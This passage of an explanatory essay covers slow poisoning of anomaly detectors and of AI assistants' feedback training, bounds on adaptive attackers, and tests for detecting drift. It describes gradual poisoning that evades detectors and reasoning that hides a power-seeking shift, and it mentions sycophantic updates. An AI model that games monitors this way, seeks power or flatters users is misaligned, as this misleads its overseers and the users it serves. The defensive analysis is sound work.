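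On clean data, the program missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker added an average of 10% more traffic for one week, the program missed 24%. When the attacker raised the volume by about 5% a week for three weeks, the program missed half. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* found that adding junk traffic gradually greatly reduced the amount an attacker needed and made the attack only moderately longer.

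Poisoning a detector slowly does not always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested detectors built from autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal sensor readings and raise an alarm when they reproduce one badly. In tests on an artificial signal, the researchers could teach a detector to ignore small attacks. Trying to teach it to ignore larger ones always triggered an alarm, either on the poisoned readings or on a clean sample kept for checking. The clean sample served the same purpose as Kongsilp's exam because the attacker could not change it.

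*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) ran two detectors together, one examining short sequences of readings and the other long ones, and raised an alarm if either detected an attack. The pair resisted gradual poisoning better than either detector alone because the attacker had to fool both. By loose analogy, a developer could compare each new checkpoint with several older ones of different ages.

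### A limit on what patience can gain

Tests of particular attacks cannot rule out a more effective one. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on the harm that any attacker could do, including one who watches every update and adapts. In its setup, the learner receives one data point at a time. Each point comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon$ and from honest users otherwise, and the attacker can choose any value within a fixed range.

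Let $\theta$ be the current model, $\ell(\theta)$ the harm it does, and $\theta'$ the model after one more update, in which the attacker's choice of data point is $z$. For any function $\lambda$ that gives each model a number, the attacker's long-run average harm is at most

$$C=\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

where "sup" means the largest value the expression can approach. The function $\lambda$ can be thought of as a measure of harm that the attacker has prepared but not yet done. An attacker might hold back now to do more damage later, but this preparation raises $\lambda$, and the formula counts the rise along with the harm. By the definition of $C$, the harm at each step is at most $C$ plus the expected fall in $\lambda$ during that step. Over many steps, these falls add up to the difference between the first and last values of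 $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ stays within a fixed range, dividing that difference by a growing number of steps brings it to zero, which leaves only $C$.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the learner estimates an average rating by moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new one, so $\theta'=(1-\eta)\theta+\eta z$ when the new rating is $z$. Honest ratings average 0, the attacker can send anything up to $r$, and the harm is the estimate itself. With $\lambda(\theta)=\theta/\eta$, the terms containing $\theta$ cancel and

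$$C=\epsilon r$$

If 1% of ratings come from the attacker and no rating can exceed 10, the estimate is at most 0.1 too high in the long run. The attacker reaches this limit by sending 10 every time, so a subtler or slower attack can't raise the estimate any further.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions about the attacker's share and the range of the data. In the allergy example, where colluders supplied 71% of the ratings on one topic, the same formula would allow a shift of 7.1. A developer could lower the limit by making each update also pull the model towards its starting point, but this would weaken what the model learns from honest feedback too.

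Bose and colleagues worked out such limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which make decisions from a weighted sum of features. They also tested the method on a simple linear model that predicts ratings of AI answers. Some training settings were much more vulnerable than others, so the calculation could help a developer choose between them. But the team left deep networks, which AI assistants use, to future work.

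### A tenth of a point every five hours

Without such a guarantee for language models, developers have to measure drift. Suppose the supplement company's feedback raises the share of allergy answers that recommend its product by 0.1 percentage points per update. With an update every five hours, the share rises by 14.4 points in 30 days (144 updates), for example from 2% to 16.4%.

The table compares a new checkpoint with older ones, assuming the older one in each comparison recommended the product in 2% of its answers. The last column shows how many test answers each checkpoint must give for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

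| New checkpoint compared with | Shift in percentage points | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| The previous one | 0.1 | 315,000 |
| One from a day earlier | 0.5 | 15,000 |
| One from a week earlier | 3.4 | 490 |
| One from 30 days earlier | 14.4 | 60 |

If the developer collects 2,000 answers from every checkpoint, comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would raise an alarm after 5% to 6% of updates, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference from before the campaign would have an 80% chance of detecting the drift by about the 15th update, after three days. However, testing 144 times a month with a 5% risk each time would produce about seven false alarms. A stricter threshold that kept the risk of any false alarm in the month to 5% would delay detection to about the 25th update, after just over five days.

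A release rule that allows "no significant regression" therefore protects against slow drift only if the comparison stays fixed. But developers can't keep the same reference forever, because the assistant's tools and intended behaviour change. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes testing each new reference against the one it replaces, which he calls a bridge test. If a deployed model may be worse than the current reference by at most $\epsilon_K$, and each of the $K$ replacements so far could lose at most $\rho_k$, the total loss since the original reference is at most

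$$\epsilon_K+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k$$

If the score may drop at most one point below the reference, replacing the reference once a month would allow a loss of up to 13 points after a year. Replacing it after every update would allow a loss of 145 points in 30 days, which is more than the entire 100-point scale, so the tolerance would not limit the loss.

Lonkar tested the framework only in a statistical simulation, where the results depended heavily on the judge that scores the answers. When the judge greatly overrated updates, a system that trusted it accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while a system that first checked the judge against a trusted evaluation accepted no harmful updates. But with 5,000 samples for each check, the second system also rejected between a quarter and a half of the useful updates.

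### What each check would miss

A fixed set of test questions gives the cleanest comparison, because any change in the results must come from the model, the judge or chance, but it misses whatever the questions do not cover. It also becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting the model after seeing the results, since they gradually fit it to the test. *RADE* (2026) recommends pairing a permanent test set with a fresh set of new kinds of requests.

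*RADE* also suggests tracking how often two consecutive versions handle the same request differently, for example when one refuses it and the other answers. This would reveal an assistant that had stopped answering medical questions, but not one that still answered and now recommended the supplement, so *RADE* advises checking the content of answers as well.

A small test may not be precise enough to detect slow drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how often two small models sought more power or resources than a task required. It used 30 questions, each worded in six ways, and first compared each model with itself to see how much the results varied by chance. The smallest shift it could reliably detect was between about 3 and 11 percentage points. Halving that threshold would take four times as many questions, so detecting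 a shift of 0.1 points would take about 30,000 questions even in the more favourable conditions.

Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide drift. He trained one model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their results on the power-seeking questions were indistinguishable. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than the copy. A developer who tested an assistant only with reasoning on could miss a change that would affect people using a faster mode without reasoning.

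Comparing an old checkpoint's answers to current requests with the current model's covers questions that nobody thought to put in a fixed test. It can't reveal a bias that the old checkpoint already had, so the developer should keep more than one, including the original release. The two models will also differ for good reasons, such as corrections that the newer one has learned, and somebody has to separate these from the bad changes. An imperfect AI judge can still help. Kaplan argues that its errors largely cancel out if it scores both models in the same way, unless the change is of a kind that the judge tends to miss. For example, the judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments often failed to recognise corrections that used information it lacked.

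Staff could test these checks by running a small campaign of false feedback against a separate copy of the model for 30 days, then seeing whether the filters catch the feedback or the tests detect the drift. Kaplan did something similar by training on known amounts of harmful advice. With reasoning off, a training set that was 25% harmful shifted the model by about 5 points, less than the 8 points his test could reliably detect. A developer who knew that limit would not take a result of "no change" as proof that the model had not drifted.

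Planting a few items gives only weak evidence that the filter works. If staff plant 20 and the filter catches all of them, it could still be missing up to 14% of similar items, at 95% confidence. A good result also wouldn't show that the filter catches attacks staff have not thought of.

Auditing each topic separately can reveal shifts that an overall average hides. If one test question in 500 concerns the allergy, a shift of 14.4 points on that topic changes the overall score by only 0.03 points. In Kaplan's first tests, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two of them had clearly shifted. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small manual test of Claude models on programming tasks. Results were stable between versions for database and login functions but changed more for tasks that required a particular data format.

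An attacker can choose a topic that the developer doesn't audit. Auditing more topics produces more false alarms. With 1,000 topics and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about 50 would look suspicious in every round even if nothing had changed. An audit by topic would also miss a model like the one in the therapy experiment, which gave most people good advice on the same topic. To detect such a model, Williams and colleagues recommend examining outputs from the conversations used in training. The developer could also ask the same test questions while posing as different kinds of users, including people who seem lonely or easily persuaded.

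*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can change or replace the model behind a name, so an outside audit can become outdated without the auditor knowing. If a developer replaces the model every five hours, it will do so more than 30 times during a week-long audit.

### When users change their minds

Suppose a topic audit finds that an assistant recommends a certain software package in 9% of relevant answers, up from 2% six months ago. This could be the result of a campaign, but the package may also have become more popular. Part of the answer comes from separating a change in the model from a change in the questions. If $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the rates at which the old and new checkpoints recommend the package, then

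$$r_{\text{new}}(\text{now})-r_{\text{old}}(\text{then})=\big[r_{\text{new}}(\text{now})-r_{\text{old}}(\text{now})\big]+\big[r_{\text{old}}(\text{now})-r_{\text{old}}(\text{then})\big]$$

where "now" and "then" refer to the questions people asked at each time. If the old checkpoint recommends the package in 6% of answers to today's questions, four of the seven points come from what users now ask, and three from what the model has learned. Lonkar's limit on total loss does not cover the first kind of change, because it assumes that the mix of test questions stays the same.

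Those three points could still be a legitimate lesson. The developer can check them against evidence that does not pass through the assistant, such as the package's security record and its use in new projects. The developer can also check the feedback log to see whether the lesson came from thousands of established users or from a few dozen recent accounts. On factual questions, such as whether a supplement cures an allergy, popularity should not count at all, because it does not affect which answer is true.

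Drift is harder to judge in matters of taste, because users' wishes are a good reason for the model to change. If people increasingly want shorter answers, comparing the model's answers with a reference from last year would wrongly flag the improvement as drift. The developer could show randomly chosen users two unlabeled answers, one old and one new, and ask which is better. An attacker would have little influence over such a panel, but its members might sincerely prefer flattery, as most of the participants who chose between three assistants did.

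OpenAI could call its popular update a mistake because it had a written standard, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A developer that wants to follow a change in users' tastes can first revise its standard and record the reason, then update the tests and the reference to match. The change is then a decision that people can question, rather than the accumulated effect of thousands of ratings. This process does not settle who is right when users and the standard disagree. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings for risky conversations may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

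Asking users again later could help separate what they want from what pleases them at the time. Some people in the Claude study sent messages the assistant had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A follow-up question a few weeks later might have recorded that regret, which a thumbs-up given when the message first appeared would have missed. But a developer who retrains every five hours would have used the thumbs-up long before then.
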